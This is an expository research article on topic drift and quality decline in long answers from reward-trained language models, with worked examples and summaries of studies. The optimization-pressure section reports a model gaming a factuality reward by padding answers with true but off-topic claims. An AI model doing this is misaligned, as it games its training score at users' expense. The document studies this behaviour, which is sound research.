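# Measuring and preventing topic drift in long outputs of reward-trained language models

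## What topic drift is and how language models come to write long answers

Topic drift occurs when a text moves away from the subject or task its prompt sets, whether or not its statements are true. In the output of language models, it is mostly a problem of long answers, because a reply of two sentences has little room to drift. The text can drift so gradually that each sentence follows sensibly from the last, so a program that compares only neighbouring sentences can miss the change.

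An invented answer shows the pattern. The prompt is "How should a city set its water tariffs?", and a model replies:

1. A city should set its water tariff so that the revenue covers the cost of running, repairing and eventually replacing the network.
2. Most of that cost is fixed, because pipes and treatment plants cost nearly the same whether people use much water or little.
3. A fixed monthly charge can therefore pay for part of the network, and a charge per cubic metre can pay for the rest.
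4. The charge per cubic metre can rise in steps, so that water for drinking and washing stays cheap and water for a swimming pool does not.
5. Steps of this kind can hurt large families, who use more water under one roof, so the city may need to give them a bigger cheap allowance.
6. Whatever structure it picks, the city should publish its prices a few years ahead, so that households and firms can plan.
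7. It should also keep the power to add a temporary surcharge when its reservoirs run low.
8. Reservoirs run lowest in long droughts, when the rivers that feed them bring in less water than people and evaporation take out.
9. Such droughts are growing more severe in many regions as the climate warms, because warmer air draws more moisture out of soil and open water.
10. The warming comes from emissions in every country, so no state can halt it alone, and governments have negotiated over it since the early 1990s.
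11. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for emissions and submits a new one every five years.
12. The talks still turn on money, above all on how much richer countries should pay to help poorer ones adapt.

Sentences 1 to 7 discuss tariffs, 8 and 9 discuss drought, and 10 to 12 discuss climate diplomacy. The text has good local coherence, because each sentence follows well from its neighbours, but poor global coherence, because the whole does not keep to one subject and purpose. The last sentence sounds a little like the first few because it mentions money and who should pay, but it is of no use to a city treasurer.

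The drift onset is the first sentence of a lasting departure from the task, which here is sentence 8. If sentence 10 had instead read, "The surcharge should therefore start automatically once storage falls below a published level," sentences 8 and 9 would have been a legitimate digression, giving background to a recommendation about tariffs. The onset depends partly on what comes later, so anyone who checks the answer while the model is still writing it cannot be sure at sentence 8 that drift has begun.

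### Drift, falsehood and repetition

Researchers have used "drift" in several senses. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) define semantic drift, which is broader than topic drift, as occurring when generated text "diverges from the subject matter designated by the prompt" and becomes less relevant, coherent or truthful as it goes on. They use this broad definition when they measure the order of correct and incorrect facts in biographies. In one example, a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea mentions that Mariah Carey is a singer. They label this true statement False because it has nothing to do with Azalea.

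Grouping the faults together was reasonable for their purpose of finding a good place to stop the text, but it makes diagnosis harder. A run of False labels near the end of an answer could mean that the model began making things up or that it drifted off topic, and these problems need different fixes. If the tariff answer claimed that pipes need no maintenance, that claim would be on task but false, and looking the fact up would fix it. Fact-checking would not fix sentence 11, which is true but off task.

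Repetition is a separate fault from topic drift, although Spataru and colleagues count it as a type of drift. One of their samples, a biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand, falls into a loop of describing her as a former flight attendant, a former actress, a former model and eventually a former Miss World. The text is useless by then, but it is still about her. A crude fix for repetition, such as penalising words the text already contains, might even encourage drift by favouring new vocabulary.

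*Projected Autoregression* (2026) defines topic drift more narrowly, as the shift in content between a text's beginning and its end. Its drift score is based on Jaccard overlap, the share of distinct words that two passages have in common, and was above 0.88 for every generation method across 50 prompts. The score is hard to interpret because it is calculated without using the prompt, and a good answer about tariffs also changes its vocabulary as it moves from the cost of pipes to the needs of large families.

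Two papers use "drift" to mean something else. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies how far a model's language departs from human language over the course of training. *Drift No More?* (2025) studies divergence across the turns of a conversation and reports that it levelled off. Neither result establishes what happens within a single long answer.

### Writing one token at a time

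Language models write by autoregressive generation. They produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and on all the text so far. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This formula doesn't require a plan. After sentence 7, the model's context contains the question about tariffs and seven sentences of the answer. The seventh ends on reservoirs, so another sentence about reservoirs is a likely continuation. Spataru and colleagues contrast this with older text generators, which planned their content explicitly, and argue that newer models put too much weight on local coherence. Their main experiments used Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Current reasoning models write out their working at length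 before they answer and can include an outline in it, but they produce the outline and the answer the same way, token by token.

Word association alone can lead a text far from its topic. *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025) gave an ordinary fine-tuned model the opening "The bat flew out of the cave and hit the". The model continued with "ground", then described Batman and the people who created him. The experimenters chose ambiguous openings to provoke this kind of drift, so the example shows how it can happen but is little evidence of how often it happens in normal use.

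The probabilities come from pretraining on a huge body of existing text. At each position, the training program gives the model the real text up to that point and adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. It minimises $-\sum_t \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$, where the $w$'s are the tokens of a real document and $\theta$ is the set of the model's adjustable numbers. This procedure is called teacher forcing. Each prediction starts from the real text, however bad the previous prediction was. When the model writes an answer, it continues from its own output instead, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias.

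A decoding rule then uses the probabilities to choose the next word. Suppose the candidates after sentence 7 are "The" at 0.5, "Reservoirs" at 0.3 and "Finally" at 0.2. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "The" on every run. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten start the next sentence with "Reservoirs". Developers usually reduce the randomness. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up, for instance, 0.9 of the probability.

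Unlucky sampling is probably not the main cause of drift, at least in the broad sense that Spataru and colleagues use. They compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling on biographies generated by Llama 2 and found no considerable difference in semantic drift, though greedy decoding produced more repetition.

A model fresh from pretraining continues documents and has not yet been trained to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations, a deadline under a gambling law, an international convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant with further training, answered the same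 prompt in two sentences. Models can therefore drift without reward training, and in this example the further training removed the drift.

### Training on preferences and rewards

Post-training, the training after pretraining, turns a model that continues documents into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction fine-tuning, which is more next-token training on example questions with good answers. These examples also influence how long the model's answers are. *LongWriter* (2024) reported that models of the time struggled to write more than about 2,000 words, and traced the limit to a shortage of long answers among the fine-tuning examples. Models fine-tuned with 6,000 added examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words wrote more than 10,000 words.

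Next comes training on preferences or rewards. The model is now the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, a rule for choosing the next token. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, or a judge does (a language model that a developer has prompted to grade or compare answers). A reward model learns from these comparisons to give the preferred answer $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_r$, by minimising

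$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability. The policy then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy on the pairs themselves. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result can take the reward model's place.

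The score is normally an outcome reward, which is a single number for the whole answer. All twelve sentences about water would share that number, even though only seven are useful.

Training on the score alone can push the policy into strange territory where the reward model's judgements are unreliable. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the penalty applies it to the policy and a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy's own starting point:

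$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the reward at the end of the answer and spread the penalty over the tokens. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 where the reference model gives it 0.1, the penalty for that token is $\beta \log 4$, or about 0.07 when $\beta$ is 0.05. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent model builders omit the penalty.

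Even when training includes a KL penalty, the penalty does little to prevent topic drift, because it measures distance from the reference model, not from the prompt. If the reference model would also have moved from reservoirs to droughts, the move adds almost nothing to the penalty.

Reward training also tends to lengthen answers. Lambert attributes this to the people who compare them, since the average rater likes a long, complete answer, which can look more thorough and trustworthy on a quick read. Developers also deliberately train models to write at length. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) used reinforcement learning, with reward models for length control, writing quality and formatting, to produce very long texts without any long example answers. The paper lists the decline of quality with length as one of the problems it aims to solve.

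### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is the push that training on a score exerts on a model, including towards flaws the score does not measure. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, this typically produces a training run that looks healthy because the score keeps climbing, while real quality rises for a time and then falls.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe a simple case of topic drift in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They wanted to train a model to give factual, detailed answers, and scored its answers with a tool that splits a text into separate claims and checks each against web search results. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The response scored well even though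 it was nearly worthless as an answer.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the factual part of their reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F)$$

where the first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. Take $\lambda = 0.1$ and two invented answers. One makes five claims about Wildes, four of them supported, and earns about 0.83. The other makes forty claims about immigration law, thirty-eight of them supported, and earns about 1.29. Training on this score favours the second answer. In the extreme case that Chen and colleagues describe, a model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question and score very well. Their remedy was a third term, a bonus when a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model.

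That term may not be enough. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with the full reward and found that the reward still rose with the number of "filler claims", true statements that do not address the prompt. Their comparison with the untrained model does not show that the reward caused the filler. When they stopped counting irrelevant claims as correct, precision on biographies fell by about 7 points for the untrained model and 4 for the trained one. On more general factual questions, it fell by about 13 and 15 points. Small differences between these numbers mean little, because the training run was shorter than the original and the relevance filter also removed many claims that human annotators judged relevant. The experiment shows that a reward can increase with off-task text, and that a model can produce such text without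 having trained on that reward.

Three questions follow. Does the quality of a long answer fall towards its end, and if so, does the answer become less relevant or only less true? Does reward training cause the fall, or does it merely leave in place a tendency from pretraining? And can a program detect drift in the tariff answer at sentence 8, or soon after, and keep the answer from reaching the Paris Agreement?

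## Where in a long answer quality falls

A position curve plots a measure of quality against place in the answer. Most curves for language models slope downwards, but where the drop occurs varies. Quality may fall after the first sentence, in the last fifth of the answer or, for contradictions in long stories, mostly before the halfway point. Nearly all of these curves measure truth rather than relevance, and most come from small or older models.

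### The semantic drift score

Spataru and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write biographies of 500 people, each from a prompt that announced a Wikipedia article about the person. They then checked the biographies with FActScore, a method from 2023. It uses a language model to break a text into atomic facts (short statements that each carry one piece of information) and checks each fact against Wikipedia. The result for each biography is a list of labels in the order of its facts, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported.

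The semantic drift score measures how cleanly such a list divides into a correct part followed by a wrong part. For labels $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and a split after fact $k$, it averages the share correct before the split and the share wrong after it:

$$\mathrm{SD}(k) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i + \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N} (1 - s_i)\right)$$

A split is permitted only if each side has at least $m$ facts, where $m$ is a parameter. The biography's score is the highest value over all permitted splits, and the split with that value is the drift point.

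Take the labels 1111011000 and require at least two facts on each side. These are the four best splits:

| Split after fact | Share correct before | Share wrong after | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/4 | 4/6 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 6/7 | 3/3 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 6/8 | 2/2 | 0.88 |

The score is 0.93, with the drift point after the seventh fact. The error in fifth place lowers the score only slightly because two correct facts follow it. The drift point therefore resembles a drift onset, which is also unaffected by a brief departure that the text recovers from.

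Llama-2-70B and GPT-4 both averaged 0.78, while Llama-2-70B's chat version and the much weaker Falcon-7B scored 0.77. The scores are nearly identical even though about 54% of GPT-4's facts had support and only 25% of Falcon-7B's did.

The score of 0.78 should be compared with a chance level higher than the 0.5 or so that Spataru and colleagues expected for a biography with no clear separation. Their figure would be right for a split fixed in advance. If the order is random and a share $p$ of the facts is correct, then on average the share correct before the split is $p$ and the share wrong after it is $1-p$, which average to 0.5. But the score uses the best split, and the best of several noisy numbers is usually higher than their mean. For example, two correct facts (1) and two wrong facts (0) have six possible orders. If the split must leave at least one fact on each side, the order 1100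 scores 1, three others (1010, 1001 and 0110) score 0.83, 0101 scores 0.5 and 0011 scores 0.17. The average score for a random order is therefore 0.69.

The problem persists in longer lists. A biography of 47 facts, 21 of them correct, is close to the average for Llama-2-70B. If the first fact is correct and the split may leave a single fact on one side, splitting after that fact gives $(1 + 26/46)/2$, or 0.78, whatever the order of the other 46. First facts in biographies tend to be easy ones, such as the person's occupation, so an average of 0.78 is weak evidence of drift by itself. Spataru and colleagues also tried larger minimums, and with at least three facts on each side, about 45% of the biographies still scored above 0.75.

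Their permutation test is more informative. It compares each biography with shuffled copies of its own labels, and choosing the best split raises the scores of both equally. For the roughly 40% of biographies that scored at least 0.75, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times each and counted how often a shuffle scored as high as the real order. The paper reports the result both as a probability below 0.02 and as fewer than 0.02% of shuffles, which differ by a factor of 100.

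Even the larger figure is convincing. Selecting the high scorers beforehand makes a low figure easier to get, but if the order were random, shuffles would still match the top 40% of biographies about a fifth of the time. So the correct facts do tend to come first in a large minority of these biographies, though the test does not cover the rest.

Drift usually starts early. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts, and only 34 of the 500 had ten correct facts before the first wrong one. The distribution of drift points by relative position is U-shaped, with a higher peak at the start than at the end. Small counts explain some of that shape, because one or two facts on one side of the drift point can easily be all correct or all wrong. But the peak in the first tenth remained when the minimum number of facts on each side was raised.

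Spataru and colleagues found no correlation between a biography's length and either its drift score or the relative position of its drift point. None of the biographies was long enough to show whether long answers drift more than short ones. They averaged 255 tokens, or roughly 190 words, and the limit was 500 tokens.

### After the first sentence

The early drift points may mean that a biography opens with its easiest facts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this with GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They note that Min and colleagues, who introduced FActScore, had already found more errors in later text. In GPT-4o's biographies of 183 people, 97% of the facts in the first sentence had support, compared with 92% in the second sentence and 91% in everything after the first sentence. Most of the fall therefore came between the first and second sentences.

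Asking for a longer biography also lowered the share of supported facts, from about 94.5% for a 100-word request to about 90.5% for a 500-word request. For topics other than people, such as the Hendra virus, the share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9% over the same range.

Zhao and colleagues then separated the effect of position from that of content. They asked for a section of varying length on a person's early life, followed by 200 words on the same person's career. If position alone reduced accuracy, the career section should have become less accurate as the first section grew. Its accuracy barely changed, from 92.5% with about 100 words before it to 92.3% with about 400. When the first section covered personal life instead, accuracy rose slightly.

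They attribute the decline to "facts exhaustion", in which the model uses its most reliable knowledge of a subject first and must then turn to less reliable details. To test this, they compared 400 words on one part of a life with 200 words on each of two parts. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% when the model wrote about one part at a time and 88.3% when it covered both. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. The gains are modest and come from one model writing a few hundred words, but they agree with the finding that accuracy did not fall when the same content came later.

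Exhaustion also fits a pattern in the Llama-2-70B biographies. Drift scores for biographies of very well-known people had a single peak, but scores for more obscure people began to separate into high and low groups. Spataru and colleagues suggest that the high scores come from biographies with a few correct statements followed by invented ones, and the low scores from biographies that mix correct and incorrect statements throughout.

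### The last fifth of a summary

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* that the end of a summary is usually its least faithful part, even though having the document in its prompt gives the model less reason to run out of facts. They gave four models Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and asked for long summaries, up to 30% of the source's length. The models often wrote less, and their long summaries of the 7,000-token texts averaged between 751 and 925 words.

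To score a summary, the experimenters had a language model break each sentence into atomic facts. A second model rated how strongly each part of the source supported each fact, and the fact kept its highest rating. They then cut the summary into five equal parts and averaged the ratings within each. Averaging their published figures over the eight source lengths gives these position curves:

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
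|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Llama's quality stays level for the first four fifths of the summary and then drops. GPT-4o mini's declines throughout. Mistral's is nearly flat, and on average is lowest in the opening. There is some doubt about which figures belong to which model, because the paper's main text gives the same numbers for Llama that an appendix gives for GPT-4o mini. The Llama row here uses the figures that are the same in two appendix tables. In both sets of figures, the last fifth is about eight points below the average of the first four.

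The Llama result also holds outside Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement on scientific papers from two collections and on government reports, and the last fifth scored below the average of the other four at every source length. The gap ranged from about 1 point to 12.

Yang and colleagues say that the problem gets worse as summaries get longer. Their figures support this for Llama and Qwen, whose average fall is about two points larger in long summaries than in those of 100 to 200 words. GPT-4o mini's average fall shrinks, from 9.7 points in short summaries to 8.4 in long ones. Mistral's pattern is flat only in its long summaries. In its short ones, the last fifth was worse than the average of the other fifths at seven of the eight source lengths.

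Quality falls at the end of 200-word summaries as well as 900-word ones, so the fall may have more to do with ending a summary than with its length. Closing sentences often generalise, and a scoring method that matches each sentence to a single part of the source could mark down a fair conclusion that draws on several parts. However, the curves leave out any damage from repetition, because the experimenters removed summaries that repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, which the models produced more often from longer sources.

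Yang and colleagues scored human-written reference summaries of news articles alongside Llama's summaries. They chose articles of around 2,000 tokens with long references. Llama's faithfulness fell below 0.6 in the final segment, while that of the human summaries dipped near the middle and recovered. This is evidence against the idea that every summary must get less faithful towards its end. It is weaker evidence about conclusions, because the references are strings of editors' highlights, which seldom have a concluding sentence.

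Yang and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. They divided the source and the summary into blocks of 100 tokens and averaged the weights linking those blocks with the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences, while in Mistral all three were similar. They also report that in most models, but not Mistral, attention concentrated more on the model's own text as the summary grew.

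The proposed mechanism is that the model gradually relies less on the source and more on its own earlier text. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, and the sharpest contrast is between just two models that differ in many other ways. To test causation, one could change only the attention weights and check whether the last fifth of the answer improved.

### Running out of things to describe

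Models that describe images also make more errors late in their answers, and experimenters have been able to change where those errors occur. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) had three such models describe 500 photographs. They recorded where each description mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph, as a fraction of the description's length. Invented objects were more frequent in the later parts.

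Zheng and colleagues then changed the context. In one experiment, they added two sentences about the picture to the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in the answer, and adding more sentences moved them earlier still. In another, they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of its original area, and again the errors came earlier.

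If being far into an answer caused the errors, neither adding sentences nor cropping should have made them appear earlier. Zheng and colleagues argue that both changes left the model with fewer real objects to mention, so it turned sooner to objects that merely seemed likely. This is close to facts exhaustion in text generation. The added sentences alone would not settle the matter, because they also lengthen the context, and an attention-based explanation might predict the same shift. Cropping adds no text, so it supports exhaustion more directly.

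When the experimenters gave each model five different prompts for the same picture, about 70% of the invented objects appeared in more than one answer. So these objects were not random slips either. The picture itself may have suggested them, as a kitchen might suggest a kettle even when there isn't one.

The three models were LLaVA 1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, all old by now, and describing a photograph is an unusual task because there is clearly a limited amount to say. A summary of a long document has much more material to draw on, but its last fifth still got worse in most of Yang and colleagues' models. Running out of material probably explains much of the decline in biographies and picture descriptions, while the decline at the end of summaries may need another explanation.

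### Long stories and newer models

Benchmarks of long writing have tended to compare whole texts of different lengths. LongGenBench (2024) is often cited for finding that models struggle when they must write 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, but this finding gives little information about which part of a text goes wrong.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) located contradictions in much longer texts from more capable models. They wrote 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and gave them to models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then searched each story for contradictions, such as a character whose appearance changes. For each contradiction, they recorded where the story first established the fact and where it contradicted it.

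Li and colleagues write that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a text, rather than at the end. But their average positions for five of the seven types of contradiction fall before 40%. Contradictions about dates and times came latest, at 49% on average, and confusions of narrative perspective came earliest, at 12%.

These seven averages are lower than they may look, and they don't suggest that a story becomes less consistent as it goes on. A contradiction needs an earlier fact to contradict, so even if contradictions were equally likely between any two points of a story, they would appear, on average, two thirds of the way through.

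The growth of errors with length is consistent with this. Li and colleagues found that the number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to a story's length, as expected if every thousand words carried about the same risk. If the risk increased towards the end, longer stories should contain disproportionately many contradictions. The fit was much looser for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (correlation 0.48) than for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.97).

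Distance from the original fact does seem to matter. On average, contradictions about geography came 31% of the story's length after the fact they contradicted, and those about dates and times came 30% after. In a 9,000-word story, that is nearly 3,000 words. Perspective confusions came within 5%. So a model can contradict something it wrote much earlier without its writing getting steadily worse.

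The counts come from a judge that misses many errors. In a trial on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, it found 550, while two professional novelists found 171. If the judge missed late contradictions more often than early ones, contradictions are concentrated even more towards the end than the counts show. Missed contradictions are a serious concern in longer texts. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that when a judge reads an entire story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it lists grows far more slowly than the story. The paper therefore has the judge count only those that appear in a fixed-length passage at the end.

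The best models also made very few detectable errors. GPT-5 averaged 0.09 contradictions per story, or about one in every eleven stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37. Even if the judge missed half of the contradictions, both models would average less than one per 9,000-word story.

Position can also be measured by turn in a conversation. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, models made more errors in later turns on tasks that required citations but fewer in later turns on coding tasks. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. However, each new turn brings a new request from the user, so these trends can't show how quality changes with position within one answer.

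Older results of this kind may not hold for current models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. They found that 44% had expired and another 34% had weakened. The expired findings include the tendency to miss facts in the middle of a long input, which is a position effect in reading. Errors about niche subjects and trouble with instructions spread over several turns had only weakened.

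That is a reason to distrust the exact numbers from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and perhaps to doubt that the effect exists in the strongest models. But it doesn't show how late decline has changed. If the decline comes mainly from small models losing track of a source, it could have faded along with the reading problem. If it comes from asking for more words than a model has reliable knowledge to fill, it should start later in better models but still appear when the subject is obscure enough or the answer long enough.

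### Less true or less relevant?

The tariff answer shows how much the result depends on the measure. If each of its twelve sentences counts as one fact and all of them are true, a checker that looks only at truth labels every sentence 1. At every split, the share of correct sentences before it is then 1 and the share of wrong sentences after it is 0, so the semantic drift score is 0.5. If the checker also marks irrelevant sentences as wrong, the labels become seven 1s followed by five 0s, and the score is 1, the maximum. Factual precision would be 100% on the truth-only labels, and a search for contradictions would find none.

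Spataru and colleagues used labels that count irrelevance as an error, so topic drift may account for part of their 0.78. Their examples mostly show other faults. In high-scoring biographies, they found repetition, invention, and a subtler fault in which the model adds loosely related material and wrongly attributes it to the subject. None of these is accurate text about the wrong subject. In an example of the third fault, the model wrote that the actor Matthew Perry belonged to a fraternity at the University of Southern California, and similar wording about the fraternity appears on his father's Wikipedia page. That error may well have begun as drift to a neighbouring subject, but the sentence is still about Perry.

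Faithfulness in a summary overlaps somewhat with relevance. If the source is a report on water tariffs, a sentence about the Paris Agreement will score badly, even if it is true, unless the report mentions the agreement. But a summary that spends its last third on a minor appendix about drought can be entirely faithful and still neglect what the reader wanted.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to observing relevance directly. They dropped the relevance check from an earlier fact-checking method, partly because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in their models' responses. Those responses were at most about 500 words long and answered requests as open as "tell me about" a person or thing, to which almost any related fact is relevant. A narrow question leaves more room for filler. Amatya and colleagues did find filler, but their figures are totals for whole answers and do not show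 whether it is concentrated at the end.

Models may drift late in a long answer because they run out of relevant knowledge. A model that has been trained to write at length, but has used up what it knows about water tariffs, can invent details or turn to a nearby subject it knows better, such as droughts or climate diplomacy. If it changes the subject, its statements would stay true, so measured factual accuracy could stay flat, or even rise, while the answer drifted away from the question.

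## Whether a model's own errors lead it further off course

Running out of relevant knowledge is one way for an answer to leave its subject. It is also possible that an answer goes wrong because it has already gone slightly wrong, with each slip making the next more likely. This is the usual reason for worrying about exposure bias, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The model sometimes chooses a token that a person would not have written at that point.
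2. The token joins the context, which now looks a little less like the human text used in teacher forcing.
3. The model predicts less well from an unfamiliar context, so another poor choice becomes more likely.
4. That choice makes the context stranger still, and so on to the end of the answer.

The first two steps follow from how the models work. The third is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed.

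### How fast errors could accumulate

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) treats text generation as imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. For a language model, the expert is whoever wrote the training text. A driving program trained to copy a careful driver has very few examples of driving at the edge of the road, so a small steering error can put it in a position it has not learned to recover from.

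Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error per token when every prediction starts from real text, and let $R$ be its total error, relative to the expert, over $T$ tokens of its own text. The bound is

$$T\varepsilon \le R \le T^2\varepsilon$$

When a model continues from its own text, one error can lead to anything from no additional errors to errors in every token after it.

Suppose the model gets one token in a thousand wrong after real text ($\varepsilon = 0.001$) and writes 500 tokens. The bound then puts the expected number of wrong tokens between 0.5 and 250. If the first wrong token made every later token wrong, the expected number would be about 107. Doubling the length to 1,000 tokens would raise that number to about 368, but the lower limit only to 1. The bound therefore allows both negligible and severe effects, so the actual effect has to be measured.

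Yann LeCun applied a cruder argument to language models in 2023. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, its chance of completing $t$ steps without an error is $p^t$. At $p = 0.99$, that chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps ($\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$) and to 0.7% after 500.

This calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that later text can't repair an earlier error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes independence because a transformer's earlier output affects what it generates next, and cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a sequence. Recent theory still assumes that errors can't be repaired. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the measured distance between a generated text and the correct one can never shrink as the texts grow.

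Requiring every token to be correct is also a harsh standard for prose. If each token is correct with probability $p = 0.99$, a 500-token answer almost certainly contains an error, but the expected number of errors is only five, which is the lower limit $T\varepsilon$. The chance of an error-free answer can therefore fall exponentially with length even when earlier errors don't make later ones more likely.

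Topic drift depends largely on whether the text returns to its subject after leaving it. Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of leaving its subject at each sentence. If it never returns, only 36% of answers are still on the subject after 50 sentences. If it has a 20% chance of returning at each sentence after it leaves, the share on the subject settles at about 91%.

Theory also gives some reason to think that next-token training need not cause errors to accumulate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that when errors do grow in practice, the cause may be architecture, data or optimisation rather than a basic limit of the method. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) sets out when errors should accumulate. It uses Hellinger distance to compare the distribution of a model's whole answers with that of real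 ones.

If some setting of the model's parameters would reproduce the true distribution, the upper bound on the model's distance from that distribution shrinks with more training data and does not depend on answer length. The model's average quality on any scale from 0 to 1, including a scale for staying on topic, then falls short of real text by no more than that distance. If no setting would reproduce the true distribution, next-token training can pick a model whose squared distance exceeds that of the best available model by a factor proportional to answer length. The second case is presumably the realistic one, since no current model is likely to be able to reproduce all human writing exactly. But the theorem describes a worst case and does not give the size of a typical loss.

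### Two experiments that disagree

Arora and colleagues measured the accumulation of error in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The model continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. Because the true probability of each next word is unknown, they used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the expert. The excess error below is the percentage by which the total error exceeded $T\varepsilon$, and the repetition score covers sequences of four tokens.

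| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five best partial texts) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Nucleus sampling (top 0.94) | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling (100 likeliest tokens) | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

They report that total error grew near-quadratically with length, but their percentages suggest slower growth. For 512 tokens, the upper limit on total error is 512 times the lower limit, and the worst result in the table is only 1.7 times the lower limit. If the excess over the lower limit rose linearly to 70% at 512 tokens, then total error grew by a factor of about 2.5 between 256 and 512 tokens. That factor would be 2 if errors did not accumulate and 4 if growth were quadratic.

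He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found almost no sign that a model's own text makes its later text worse. They trained a transformer and an older type of network on Wikipedia, then gave each the first 20 words of an article followed by a passage of 20 to 60 words, either the article's real text or the model's own continuation. If a model's own text did harm, the next 20 words it wrote should have been worse after its own passage than after the real one, and the gap should have widened as the passage grew.

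The real passage raised automatic scores of quality and diversity by about 1% at most, and the effect did not grow in a way that would suggest errors were accumulating. Passages of 80 or 100 words gave similar results. When the next 20 words followed real text, human raters scored them about 1% higher for quality and about 3% higher for fit with the preceding text, again with no strong trend.

The models also recovered when the words of the real passage were shuffled. The intact version scored 6% to 10% higher, but this gap shrank as the models wrote more. Tianxing He and colleagues call this self-recovery and suggest that it may counteract exposure bias.

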